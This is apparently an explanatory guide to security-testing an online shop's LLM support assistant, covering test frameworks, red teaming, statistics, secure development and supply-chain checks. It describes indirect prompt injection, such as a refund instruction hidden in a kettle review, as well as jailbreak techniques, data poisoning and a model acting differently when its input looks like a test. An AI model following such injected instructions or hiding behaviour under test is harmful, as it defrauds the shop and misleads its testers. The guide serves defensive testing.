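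3. They run each case several times on a copy of the whole product, with invented customers and a payment system that moves no real money.
4. A person or a program grades each result.
5. The shop compares the results with its limits and reads the failures.
6. Engineers fix the problems.
7. Testers run the old cases again, together with some new ones.

### Setting limits and running the tests

In its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises teams to set their limits before testing, so that they cannot adjust them to suit the results. A team may still change a limit afterwards, but it should document the evidence for the change.

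Some failures are too serious to judge by an overall pass rate. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe, so a chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. But for outputs that could seriously mislead citizens, a single failure calls for investigation whatever the overall score. IMDA calls such rules "hard gates". The shop could set a hard gate for revealing another customer's order and tolerate a blunt tone in 2% of replies. Where no limit is obvious, IMDA suggests comparing the product with its previous version or with human performance. For example, the shop could require the assistant to make no more wrong refunds than its employees do.

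Testing the whole product shows what a customer or attacker would experience, but it can hide faults in individual components. Suppose a hostile email gets the model to request a $500 refund and the payment code refuses it. The test passes because no money moves, even though the model followed the attacker's instructions and only the payment code stopped the refund. Testers should therefore record both the attempted tool call and the final outcome. IMDA recommends testing components for the same reason, either in isolation or by removing one and seeing how the results change.

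Indirect prompt injection needs its own tests. Testers list every source the assistant reads, plant instructions in a few of them, and then send an ordinary request that makes the assistant retrieve the planted text. At the shop, a tester could hide a refund instruction in a kettle review and then ask whether the kettle has a filter. The assistant passes if it answers the question and does nothing else.

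If a fix changes the system prompt, IMDA advises running the full set of tests again, because a change that fixes one failure can cause another. The retest should also include new cases, since an engineer might have blocked only the exact words of a hostile email, so that the old test passes but a reworded email still works. The shop should also retest when the developer replaces the model, and it can run some of the tests at every build.

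### Three guides compared

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a standards body, and OWASP have also published test guides. The table compares them with IMDA's.

| | OWASP | WDTA | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | Application, model, infrastructure and data | The model | The application, then its components |
| Test cases | 32 named tests | At least 1,000 prompts, at up to four levels of attack | Public or custom prompts, usually 30–50 for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one |
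| Result | Signs of failure for each test | A score out of 100 and one of four ratings | Rates that the organisation compares with its own limits |

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is the most useful of the three for deciding what to test. It has 14 tests for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. Several of these tests cover problems that a team worried about prompt injection could overlook, such as exhausted resources and users who rely too heavily on the system. An unofficial summary, skills.cat's *OWASP AI Testing*, gives an objective, an approach, signs of failure and remedies for each test. For example, to check whether customers' inputs leak, a tester looks for one user's text in another user's session and examines how the cache handles sensitive content. This test would catch the shop's problem with saved replies. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI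 Testing Guide Explained* dates the guide's first version to November 2025, and OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for early-stage work.

WDTA's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) gives more exact instructions. All 17 lead authors worked for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and the reviewers included employees of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The method sorts attacks into four levels by what the attacker knows:

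- L1 attacks are ordinary questions, reworded in bulk.
- L2 attacks use known tricks, such as role play or hidden wording.
- L3 attackers adapt their prompts to the model's replies, or reuse prompts that worked on an openly available model.
- L4 attackers have the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to a prompt will work best.

Testers measure the attack success rate at each level, and the score is 100 minus the weighted average of these rates. For a model with private parameters, WDTA suggests weights of 40% for L1, 40% for L2 and 20% for L3. If no L1 or L2 attack succeeds but 45% of L3 attacks do, the average is 0.2 × 45% = 9%, so the model scores 91, which WDTA rates "Outstanding". But a persistent thief would use L3 attacks, and almost half of them would succeed. The weights are at fault, because 40% of the score comes from questions that barely attack the model.

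A model that refuses everything would score 100, because the score does not count refusals of harmless requests. WDTA records how often a model declines risky prompts but leaves out the false-positive rate. The method is better suited to comparing models before the shop chooses one than to approving a finished assistant. A companion standard from WDTA (2024) covers whole applications, including the choice of model and the retrieval system.

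IMDA recommends that teams also measure performance when nobody is attacking, so that they can detect an assistant that is safe but useless. Its guidance draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in real tests. The main difficulty in comparing results is that each organisation chooses its own limits, so two products can both pass with very different failure rates. IMDA also leaves methods for agents to later versions, so the shop has to write its own tests of the refund tool. It could start from OWASP's test for the limits of agentic behaviour.

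These guides do not replace a conventional penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into the website, database and payment system. A thief who finds an unprotected payment address on the shop's server can exploit it without manipulating the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* leaves penetration testing to other resources, and IMDA describes tests with adversarial prompts as necessary but insufficient.

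### Benchmarks, generated attacks and human testers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method. In automated red teaming, a program writes attacks and usually revises them after reading the replies. In human red teaming, people do this themselves. OWASP's red teaming guide (2025) covers issues ranging from weaknesses in the model to the way a product connects to other systems.

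| Method | What it finds best | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Known attacks and mistakes that return after a change | Low once the cases exist | High: anyone can run the same cases |
| Automated red teaming | Variations on known attacks, and weaknesses that take several attempts to reach | Moderate: many calls to the attacking model, the product and the grader | Medium: a new run produces different attacks |
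| Human red teaming | Attacks that depend on knowing the business, language or customers | High: skilled people's time | Low: results depend on who takes part, though others can replay the successful attacks |

The difference in cost can be large. If an email and its reply use 2,000 tokens and the model costs $3 per million tokens, running 1,000 emails ten times each costs $60. If a tester charges $100 an hour and needs ten minutes to write and try each attack, 386 attacks cost about $6,400.

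*TeleAI-Safety* (2025) is a shared benchmark that combines 342 test samples in 12 risk categories with 19 attack methods. It also includes 29 defences and 19 ways of grading the outputs. Tests on 14 models revealed weaknesses that many of them shared, failures peculiar to individual models, and trade-offs between safety and usefulness. The code is public, so anyone can rerun the benchmark. But each risk category has fewer than 30 samples on average, and the samples can't cover details of a particular deployment, such as the shop's refund policy.

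Automated methods can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses. In a University of Washington thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar tested LLM applications with a fixed list and with attacks that a program evolved over several generations. The evolved attacks succeeded within three to five generations against applications that had resisted the fixed list. But the program relies on a grader to decide which attacks to develop. If the grader mistakes an empty promise of a refund for a real one, the program can spend many generations getting better at extracting empty promises.

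Programs can also expand a set of test questions written by people. In one of IMDA's cases, the software company Fourtitude wrote 68 questions on sensitive subjects for its customer-service chatbots, and the testing company AIDX used LLMs to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts. This takes little work, but the prompts probably don't cover any subject missing from the original questions.

People are better at working out what an attacker would want from a particular product. CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages on WhatsApp. The testing company Advai first tested it with public benchmarks, including 300 samples from a set of direct attacks and 100 from a set of indirect injections. Its testers then wrote 386 prompts for CheckMate, using role play, doctored content and subtle imitations of scams. IMDA concludes that these tailored tests were essential for uncovering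 weaknesses unique to the service. The conclusion is plausible, but Advai sells this kind of testing, and IMDA's summary gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how much the 386 prompts added to the benchmarks.

IMDA ran another human testing exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024, bringing in experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries. They found biased answers in ordinary use as well as under attack. A tester who knew only English and looked only for jailbreaks would have missed many of these answers.

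Whatever method the shop chooses, its testers should continue the conversation after a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested leading closed models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. A shop that chooses its model by single-prompt results could pick one that does badly when a customer keeps replying. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, but their finding is consistent with the thesis on evolved attacks.

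### Success rates and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their stated goal. If 10 of 1,000 malicious emails cause an assistant to issue a refund, the rate is 1%. The rate depends on the attacks as well as the assistant, so a tester can lower it by adding weak attacks. Two rates are comparable only if the testers used the same attacks, counted the same outcome as success and allowed the same number of attempts.

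A low rate for one attempt can become a high risk over many. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate for one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
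| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Limits on how many emails one account can send therefore reduce a thief's chances as well as the shop's bill.

The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which they may not be. A 1% rate could mean that every hostile email works once in 100 tries, because the software picks tokens partly at random. The thief can then resend the same email until it works. It could also mean that one email in 100 works every time and the other 99 never work. Resending a failed email then gains him nothing, but once he finds the one that works, he can use it from every account he controls. Testers can tell these cases apart by running each email several times. A thief who learns from each refusal will probably do better than the formula predicts.

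### What a clean result proves

Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate could be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that no attack succeeds in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

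After 300 trials without a successful attack, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, a thief with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, the shop would need about 5,800 such trials.

IMDA suggests up to 200 prompts for a wider topic, but even if none produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%. IMDA acknowledges that rare failures need far larger tests, but it underestimates how large. It states that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. By the formula for repeated attempts, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of revealing such a failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

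Repeating a test does not always add independent evidence. Testers who run 30 emails ten times each have 300 results but only 30 different attacks. If success depends mainly on an email's wording, the upper bound on a new email's success rate is closer to 10% than to 1%.

When some attacks succeed, the shop should look at the range of success rates that fit the results. Suppose it accepts a 5% success rate for minor failures, and three of 100 test attacks succeed. The measured rate of 3% is below the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If 30 of 1,000 succeed, the interval is about 2% to 4.3%, entirely below the limit.

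WDTA tries to set the sample size in advance, but its figures are too low. It asks for a relative error of at most 20% with 95% confidence, so a measured rate of 10% should be accurate to within two percentage points. It lists 643 samples for this case, which gives about 91% confidence, while the usual formula gives 864. Its minimum of 1,000 prompts is also too low for part of the 1% to 10% range of attack success rates it expects. Even by its own tables, 1,000 samples meet the 20% target only when roughly 7% or more of the attacks succeed. The minimum for L3 is 100 prompts, so the result for the most realistic attacks is the least precise.

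### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Testers who run thousands of trials usually need a program to grade the results. A fixed rule is best when the outcome is easy to check. For refund fraud, for example, the test payment system can record whether a request arrived and for how much. It is harder to judge whether a reply misleads a customer, so teams often use another LLM as the grader. IMDA warns that such graders can be inconsistent between runs and favour long answers, and advises having experts check a sample.

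Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real attack successes that it recognises. Its specificity, c, is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. If the true success rate is p, the grader reports a rate q, made up of the real successes it catches and the failures it mistakes for successes:

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

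p = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

If the grader reports a 10% success rate, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 5.9%. In 1,000 trials, about 59 attempts really succeed. The grader correctly identifies 53 of them and wrongly counts 47 of the 941 failures as successes, so almost half of the 100 reported successes are mistakes.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and c. If the shop hand-checks 200 failed attacks and finds that the grader was right about 190, the specificity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97.6%. Across that interval, the corrected success rate goes from about 1% to about 9%. Checking more of the grader's work would narrow this range more than running more attacks. The formula can also give a negative rate, which usually means the true rate is low or the grader's specificity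 is higher than the shop estimated.

Agreement with human judgement is a poor substitute for these two numbers. Jannawar reports 94.5% agreement for a model that graded outputs. That may be a good result, but if only 5% of attacks succeed, a grader that marks every attack as a failure is right 95% of the time, even though its sensitivity is zero.

### What a pass leaves open

All these calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those. The shop might test 10,000 hostile emails without a single success and then lose money to an instruction hidden in a photograph of a broken kettle, because no tester thought of photographs. In another of IMDA's cases, the testing company Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot in English and Chinese. Guardrails that could pass in English failed in Chinese. More English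 tests would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing this problem, which only a more varied set of tests could show.

Results on public benchmarks can also mislead, because a developer may have trained its model on the test prompts, either deliberately or because they appeared on web pages in the training data. The model can then refuse those prompts but comply with new ones that ask for the same thing. The shop can check for this by having someone write new attacks with the same goals and similar difficulty. If 1% of the public attacks succeed but 8% of the new ones do, the 1% figure is a poor measure of the assistant's resistance. The shop should keep its own test cases private and replace some of them regularly, especially after sharing them with a supplier.

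A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. If every test customer is called Jane Doe and has order number 12345, the model might be more cautious than usual, which would make the assistant look safer than it is. Testers can make their cases more realistic by basing them on real emails with the personal details replaced, and by giving the invented customers plausible order histories. They can also compare test results with live use. If the assistant requests a refund for 5% of ordinary test emails but 15% of similar real ones, something differs between the two settings, though the rates alone do not identify the cause. Even if the rates are close, the model might still treat a hostile email differently in testing and in live use.

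These problems affect limits in ordinary code much less, because engineers can test those limits without the model. To test the refund cap, they can request $50.00, then $50.01, then two simultaneous refunds that together exceed the cap. A few dozen well-chosen requests can establish more about the shop's largest possible loss than thousands of emails to the assistant.

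## Moving security checks earlier in development

The shop can test its refund cap before it has chosen a model, because the cap is ordinary code. Software engineers call this kind of early checking "shift-left", after diagrams that show a project running from planning on the left to maintenance on the right. Smith (2001) described the idea under that name in *Shift-Left Testing*, an article in a programmers' magazine.

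Smith was testing a new log-in system for an operating system at the computer maker Compaq. Testers there usually waited for a build, a version of the program assembled for testing, but Smith joined the programmers while they were still writing the specification. He noticed that a successful log-in would not prove that the new code had run, so he asked the programmers to make the code write certain messages to a log. This took almost no effort at that stage and would probably have been impractical later. The messages let him automate his tests. He tested changes before they went into a build, ran a few tests on most builds and saved the complete set for the important ones.

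Smith reports that the team took minutes to fix bugs that used to take days, and that he needed at least 75% less test hardware for most builds. These are one engineer's figures for his own project. Security teams have since adopted the term "shift left". IBM's *What is shift-left security?* lists the main practices as threat modelling, secure coding, security testing and automated checks on each code change.

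### The support assistant, stage by stage

The first check comes before any development. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes planning as a choice between creating a model, customising an existing one and building a RAG application. Before choosing, the shop should ask whether it needs a model at all. If most customers only want to know where their parcel is, a tracking page can show them, and without a model it is immune to prompt injection. An employee could find out what customers ask about by spending a day sorting a few hundred old emails by subject.

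If the shop does need a model, it reviews the design before anyone writes code. Someone who did not work on the design goes through the threat model and lists what each tool can read, change or spend. In the shop's first design, the search could read every customer's orders and the $50 limit existed only in the system prompt. A reviewer could find both faults on a diagram. The design review is also the time to ask for features that make testing easier, as Smith did. For the assistant, that means logging refused tool calls as well as successful ones, so testers can see which calls the model attempted.

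Next, the shop checks whether it has the right to use the data. Customers who wrote in about a broken kettle may not have agreed to let the shop send their emails to a model developer or use them for training. Mistakes in training are especially hard to undo. The shop can delete an email from a search index in minutes, but if it has used that email to fine-tune a model (train it further on the shop's own examples), it may have to repeat the training without the email.

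The shop then puts its prompts and settings under version control, which records every change to a file and who made it. These files should include the system prompt, tool descriptions, model version, filter thresholds and refund limits, because changing any of them can change how the assistant behaves. IBM recommends a program that scans each change for passwords and blocks any change that contains one. This would catch a database password that an employee pasted into the system prompt. Version control also lets the shop restore an old prompt when a new one causes trouble.

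Each change triggers the payment code tests and a small attack suite of perhaps 30 hostile emails that cover every tool and the worst outcomes. At the token prices used earlier, running the 30 emails costs 18 cents. A full suite of 300 emails, run ten times each, costs $18 and takes much longer, so the shop runs it only before a release.

Finally, the shop gives the new version to a few customers. If 100 of its 10,000 monthly emails go to the new version and employees read every reply, they have an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects one email in 50, but only about a 10% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. A small release therefore reveals common faults and limits the damage from rare ones. It protects less well against attackers, because if the shop picks 1% of accounts at random, a thief with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting access to the new version. The refund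 caps therefore need to be in place before this release.

### What NIST adds for generative models

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework lists practices for any kind of software, such as protecting code from tampering and testing it before release. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) extend it to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST numbers SP 800-218A. They comment on many of the existing tasks and add six new ones. Three of the new tasks, with codes beginning PW.3, form a new practice on data integrity.

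| New task | What it asks for | Who does it for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Monitor development systems for suspicious activity | Both the shop and the model's developer |
| PS.1.2 | Protect training and test data from theft and tampering | The developer for training data; the shop for its test emails |
| PS.1.3 | Protect the model's parameters and configuration | Mainly the developer |
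| PW.3.1 | Look for poisoning, bias and tampering before using data | The developer, or the shop if it fine-tunes a model |
| PW.3.2 | Record where data came from, and which data have no known source | The same |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial examples in training and test data | The developer for training; the shop for its hostile emails |

Booth and colleagues advise organisations to consider limiting the use of a model trained on sensitive data to people who are already allowed to see that data. A model fine-tuned on customers' emails would therefore be unsuitable for answering customers, who aren't allowed to read each other's emails. The shop avoids this problem by using RAG to look up only the sender's own emails.

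Booth and colleagues also recommend testing a model again whenever someone retrains it or adds a data source, and setting criteria for when to stop using it or return to an earlier version. For example, the shop could decide in advance that employees will answer all emails after a confirmed leak.

The document is a starting point for planning and does not specify how many test failures should block a release of the shop's system. It does not cover deployment or operation. The new data practice covers data for training, fine-tuning, alignment (training a model towards preferred behaviour) and testing, but does not mention retrieved documents such as the shop's product reviews.

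### Gaps in the lifecycle frameworks

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, argue that existing frameworks divide the work in the wrong places for security analysis. Most follow the order in which engineers work or the logic of regulation. The paper identifies four gaps:

- Broad stages combine activities that face different attackers.
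- Security tasks such as red teaming and signing model files have no clear stage of their own.
- No framework covers the whole lifecycle together with daily operations and governance.
- Governance rules are not tied to the stages where they apply.

Batzolis and colleagues start a new stage whenever there is a material change in who could attack, what they could reach or how. This gives 32 stages, 13 of them new as separate stages. For example, the paper separates updates from the first delivery of a model, because updates often arrive automatically and without review. Other new stages cover agents' permissions and decommissioning. If a shop closes its assistant but forgets to cancel the assistant's access keys, a thief may still be able to use them.

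The paper also treats the software that builds and tests a product as a target. An attacker who controls it could insert a poisoned model, falsify the test records, turn off the guardrails and suppress the alerts. The shop should therefore restrict who can change its attack suite as carefully as who can change its payment code.

The paper's other main finding is that the most important decisions are made early, before most of the formal evidence is produced. Batzolis and colleagues classified 33 governance provisions. Of the 11 that apply to data and model development, ten shape decisions, while all 22 that apply later produce evidence such as logs and reports. A deployer usually cannot see how the developer made the early decisions.

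The classification is the researchers' own, and parts of the argument are overstated. The paper describes enforcement of the EU AI Act as absent at the early stages, although its table places the Act's rules on data quality there. It also describes all 13 stages as absent from earlier frameworks, but lists two of those frameworks as including decommissioning. The model is based on an analysis of earlier literature, and nobody has yet shown that teams find more flaws with 32 stages than with five. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that so many stages are hard to use and suggest starting with four layers (data, model, distribution and application), which are enough for a small organisation.

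### When random failures block a release

A release gate is a check that a build must pass before release. Suppose a build is sound, but each of 300 tests has a 0.5% chance of failing anyway, because the model happens to produce a bad answer or the grader makes a mistake. If the failures are independent, the chance that every test passes is 0.995^300, or about 22%. A gate that allows no failures would therefore block about 78% of sound builds.

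Engineers who face such a gate will be tempted to rerun the suite until it passes, which takes 4.5 attempts on average. Rerunning also lets bad builds through. If a change makes one test fail half the time, the whole suite still passes in 11% of runs, or about once every nine attempts.

Running each test ten times gives the shop more data. It can then set limits on both the total number of failures and the number for any one test. The table shows how often different rules would block a sound build and two kinds of bad build.

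| Rule | Sound build | Every test fails twice as often | One test fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 runs | 78% | 95% | 89% |
| At most 4 failures in 300 runs | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| At most 25 failures in 3,000 runs | 0.6% | 79% | 10% |
| No test fails more than 2 of its 10 runs | 0.4% | 3% | 95% |
| Both of the last two rules | 1% | 80% | 95% |

Allowing a few failures in a single run of the suite solves the first problem but misses most bad builds. When the suite is run ten times, the limit on total failures catches a general decline, and the limit on failures per test catches a new weakness in one place.

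Real tests fail at different rates. If a difficult test fails 20% of the time on the current version, about a third of suites would exceed the limit of two failures. The shop should measure how often each test fails on a version it trusts and use that rate to set the limit. Booth and colleagues suggest considering human review for results beyond a risk threshold, so an employee could read the failures before deciding.

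For the most serious failures, one confirmed case should still block a release. If a person confirms that the assistant revealed another customer's order, the shop should block the release even if the other 2,999 runs passed. This rule doesn't block sound builds at random as long as ordinary code prevents the leak, because a correct access check gives the same answer every time. If the shop relies on the model alone to prevent leaks, and it fails in 0.5% of attempts, then 20 leak tests run ten times each would block 63% of builds. Blocking those builds is correct, and the shop needs to change the design.

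### Whether late fixes cost more

Companies often justify early checks by claiming that late fixes cost many times more. Smith called this "well known" in 2001 but gave no data. Synopsys, a vendor of security tools, has claimed that the cost increases exponentially, citing IBM's Systems Sciences Institute.

A popular set of figures in a textbook by Roger Pressman puts the relative cost of correcting an error at 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. In *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the evidence behind software engineering claims, traced Pressman's figures to 1981 course notes from an IBM institute that was essentially a training programme for the company's employees. Bossavit found no claim that the institute had collected the data itself. Any projects behind the figures date from 1981 or earlier.

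Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) is a better source. It uses 1970s data from large projects at four companies and shows that delay raises the cost of fixing a defect about 100-fold in larger projects and much less in small ones. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every citation for this effect led back to the book or Boehm's related work. The original data points are unpublished, so nobody can check them.

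Menzies and colleagues tested whether defects take longer to remove later in development, using data on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers recorded when they introduced and removed each defect and how many minutes they worked. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, then compared the median times for early and late removals.

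| Defect introduced in | Removed in an early review | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Most of the differences were too small or too variable to distinguish from chance. The exception was planning errors, which took three times as long in tests of individual components (24 minutes) as in an early review (8 minutes).

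The study is strong evidence against a universal law of rising costs, but it does not rule out large increases in some settings. Every project used the Team Software Process, a method that emphasises early reviews and careful records. Two of the researchers worked for the organisation that developed it. Most projects were small, with a median team of six. The data stop before delivery, so they cannot be used to test the claim about fixes after release. Menzies and colleagues mention workshop reports from Toshiba and IBM that fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times more after delivery, but neither company provided the raw data.

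Some errors may be worse when found late. Computer Things' *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), a newsletter article that reviews this research, tentatively concludes that the slowest errors to fix tend to be design problems, such as features that interfere with each other. For the shop, one example might be a shared administrator account that ten tools have come to depend on. But ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that early detection also costs money, and some mistakes only appear when people run the finished software.

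Whether an early check saves money can depend on how much more a fix would cost later. Suppose a design review costs $1,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that costs $500 to fix immediately. If the fix would cost three times as much later, the review saves an average of $200 on repairs, which is less than its price. If the fix would cost 100 times as much, the average saving is $9,900.

The shop has a better reason to check early, because an attacker can use a security flaw until someone fixes it. If that flaw has a 5% chance of causing a $400,000 data theft, the review prevents an average loss of $4,000, regardless of what a late repair would cost.

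### Checks that cannot move

Some checks, such as those on a supplier's model update, have to wait until the assistant is in use because what they test does not exist earlier. The shop can run its full suite before switching to the new version if the supplier lets it stay on the old one. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the shop can only discover the change afterwards, perhaps by running the small suite against the live model every night.

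Retrieved content also changes after release, so the shop has to keep scanning new product reviews for hidden instructions.

Real customers do things that testers did not think of. After a wave of fraudulent delivery messages, for example, worried customers might forward them to the shop and ask whether they are genuine. The assistant would then be reading text that criminals wrote, even though the customers sending it mean no harm. Engineers also can't add a new attack technique to the test suite until somebody has discovered it, and until then the shop depends on its refund caps.

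IBM recommends combining early security checks with "shift-right" checks, which run while customers use the product. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, although their document leaves guidance on operating models to other documents.

Developers should also use the results of runtime checks. When a hostile email gets past the filter, an engineer can add it to the small suite to check that later changes do not bring the weakness back. The shop should be more careful about using live emails to fine-tune a model, because Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can plant harmful examples in feedback that later becomes training data. A thief could send hundreds of invented complaints to train the next version to always give full refunds for cracked kettles, so an employee should review the emails before they are used for training.

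## Checking models, data and software from suppliers

The shop wrote very little of the software in its assistant. It rents its model, so customers' emails go to the model's developer. It could keep the emails on its own computers by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. The shop would then have to choose and check several components that the developer now looks after.

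### The components and what the shop can check

| Component | What it does | What the shop can check | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writes replies and tool calls | Who published it, whether the files are intact, how it performs in tests | Behaviour that somebody planted during training |
| Fine-tuning data | Teaches the model from the shop's old emails | Which account sent each email | A plausible complaint that a thief invented |
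| Adapter | Adds a small set of parameters that adjusts the base model | The same as for the base model, and test results with and without the adapter | Planted behaviour |
| Embedding model | Turns text into numbers for the search | The publisher, the files, and whether the search finds the right documents | Planted errors that affect only certain phrases |
| Serving software | Loads the model and passes requests to it | The version, known flaws and often the source code | Flaws that nobody has reported |
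| Libraries | Do routine jobs inside the other programs | The same, including any further libraries they load | The same |
| Tool connectors | Link the model to services such as parcel tracking | The tool's description and the data the shop sends | What the outside company does with the data |

An organisation that rents its model cannot check the model's files or the software that serves it. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) at Oxford found that deployers increasingly rely on components they do not control, which makes the components' origins hard to trace.

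### How model signing works

If the shop downloads a model from a public hub, it needs to know that the files are the ones the developer published. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The format relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing any part of a file changes its hash.

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model, including the settings.
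2. The developer lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the signature alongside the model.
4. The shop checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a publisher it trusts.
5. The shop computes the hashes again from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest.
6. The shop's software loads the model only if every hash matches.

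One signature covers the whole list, so an attacker cannot combine genuine files from different versions. CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. It advises users to verify the files after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them. Checking only at download would miss a change an intruder made on the shop's server a month later.

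If the shop follows these steps, a compromised hub cannot alter the model unnoticed. But the shop's software must also reject unsigned models, since an attacker can delete a signature. Attackers who steal a signing key can sign their own files, so some developers now use certificates that expire soon after they are issued.

A valid signature on a model, like one on an MCP server, shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is free of planted behaviour. A developer may unknowingly sign a model whose training data an attacker poisoned, and a malicious publisher can sign a model in which it planted the behaviour itself.

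Developers can also sign claims about a model, such as its test scores or the data it learned from. The signature shows who made the claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. CoSAI suggests that users stop trusting a publisher who makes a false claim, but this doesn't protect the first users harmed by it. CoSAI also states, without citing any law, that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This goes too far, because a signature could just as well help an injured customer prove who published the model.

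CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, companies sign their model files. At the second, they link the signature of a fine-tuned model to that of its base model. At the third, their software reads detailed signed records and blocks any model that breaks company policy. The first level is enough for the shop to check a download, provided the publisher signs its models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

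### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code as they load. Pickle, a file format built into Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can start other programs, so a malicious pickle file could give an attacker control of the shop's server as soon as the shop loads the model.

Safer formats such as Safetensors store only the model's parameters and labels describing them, so the file contains no code for the loading program to run. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, recommends such formats and says they rarely have significant downsides. It also cites 2025 research in which malicious model files continued to reach popular sharing platforms without triggering security checks, so the shop should not rely on a platform's own scan.

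A safer format does not change what the model has learned, so a poisoned model behaves the same way in Safetensors as in pickle. A model package can also include installation scripts, which the shop should read or refuse to run.

### ShadowMQ

Pickle also caused a series of flaws in serving software. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, the company's researchers found in 2024 that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickle data over the network without checking who had sent it. An attacker who could reach the server could run code on it.

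The researchers then found nearly identical code in other products. Developers had copied it from one project to another, sometimes a whole file at a time. One file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) covered the findings in November 2025. The table lists the remedies Oligo reported.

| Product | Maker | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
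| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data (October 2024) |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a safe engine the default in place of the affected one (May 2025) |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Added a check that messages come from a trusted sender (May 2025) |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with another data format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
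| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, for research | None |

Signing the model would not have prevented the attack, which goes through the server and does not alter the model's files. Besides installing the latest version, an organisation that runs any of these products should keep the server off the public internet and require its other programs to authenticate. It should also check whether SGLang and Sarathi-Serve now have full fixes.

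Oligo Security found thousands of exposed connections on the internet that used the same messaging software, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. It does not report how many belonged to servers that attackers could have taken over. Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack, but four makers changed their software, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

### The AI bill of materials

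When a flaw like this becomes public, a company first has to find out whether it uses the affected software. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. On 12 May 2026, the G7's cybersecurity working group published minimum elements grouped into seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The table shows a simplified record the shop could keep.

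| Field | Example entry | Question it answers in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, publisher, hash | Is this the model that researchers found to be poisoned? |
| Origin | The base model and any adapters | Does our model descend from that one? |
| Datasets | The shop's emails from 2025; the base model's data, "not disclosed" | Did the model learn from the corrupted dataset? |
| Software | Serving software and libraries, with versions | Do we run the version with the flaw? |
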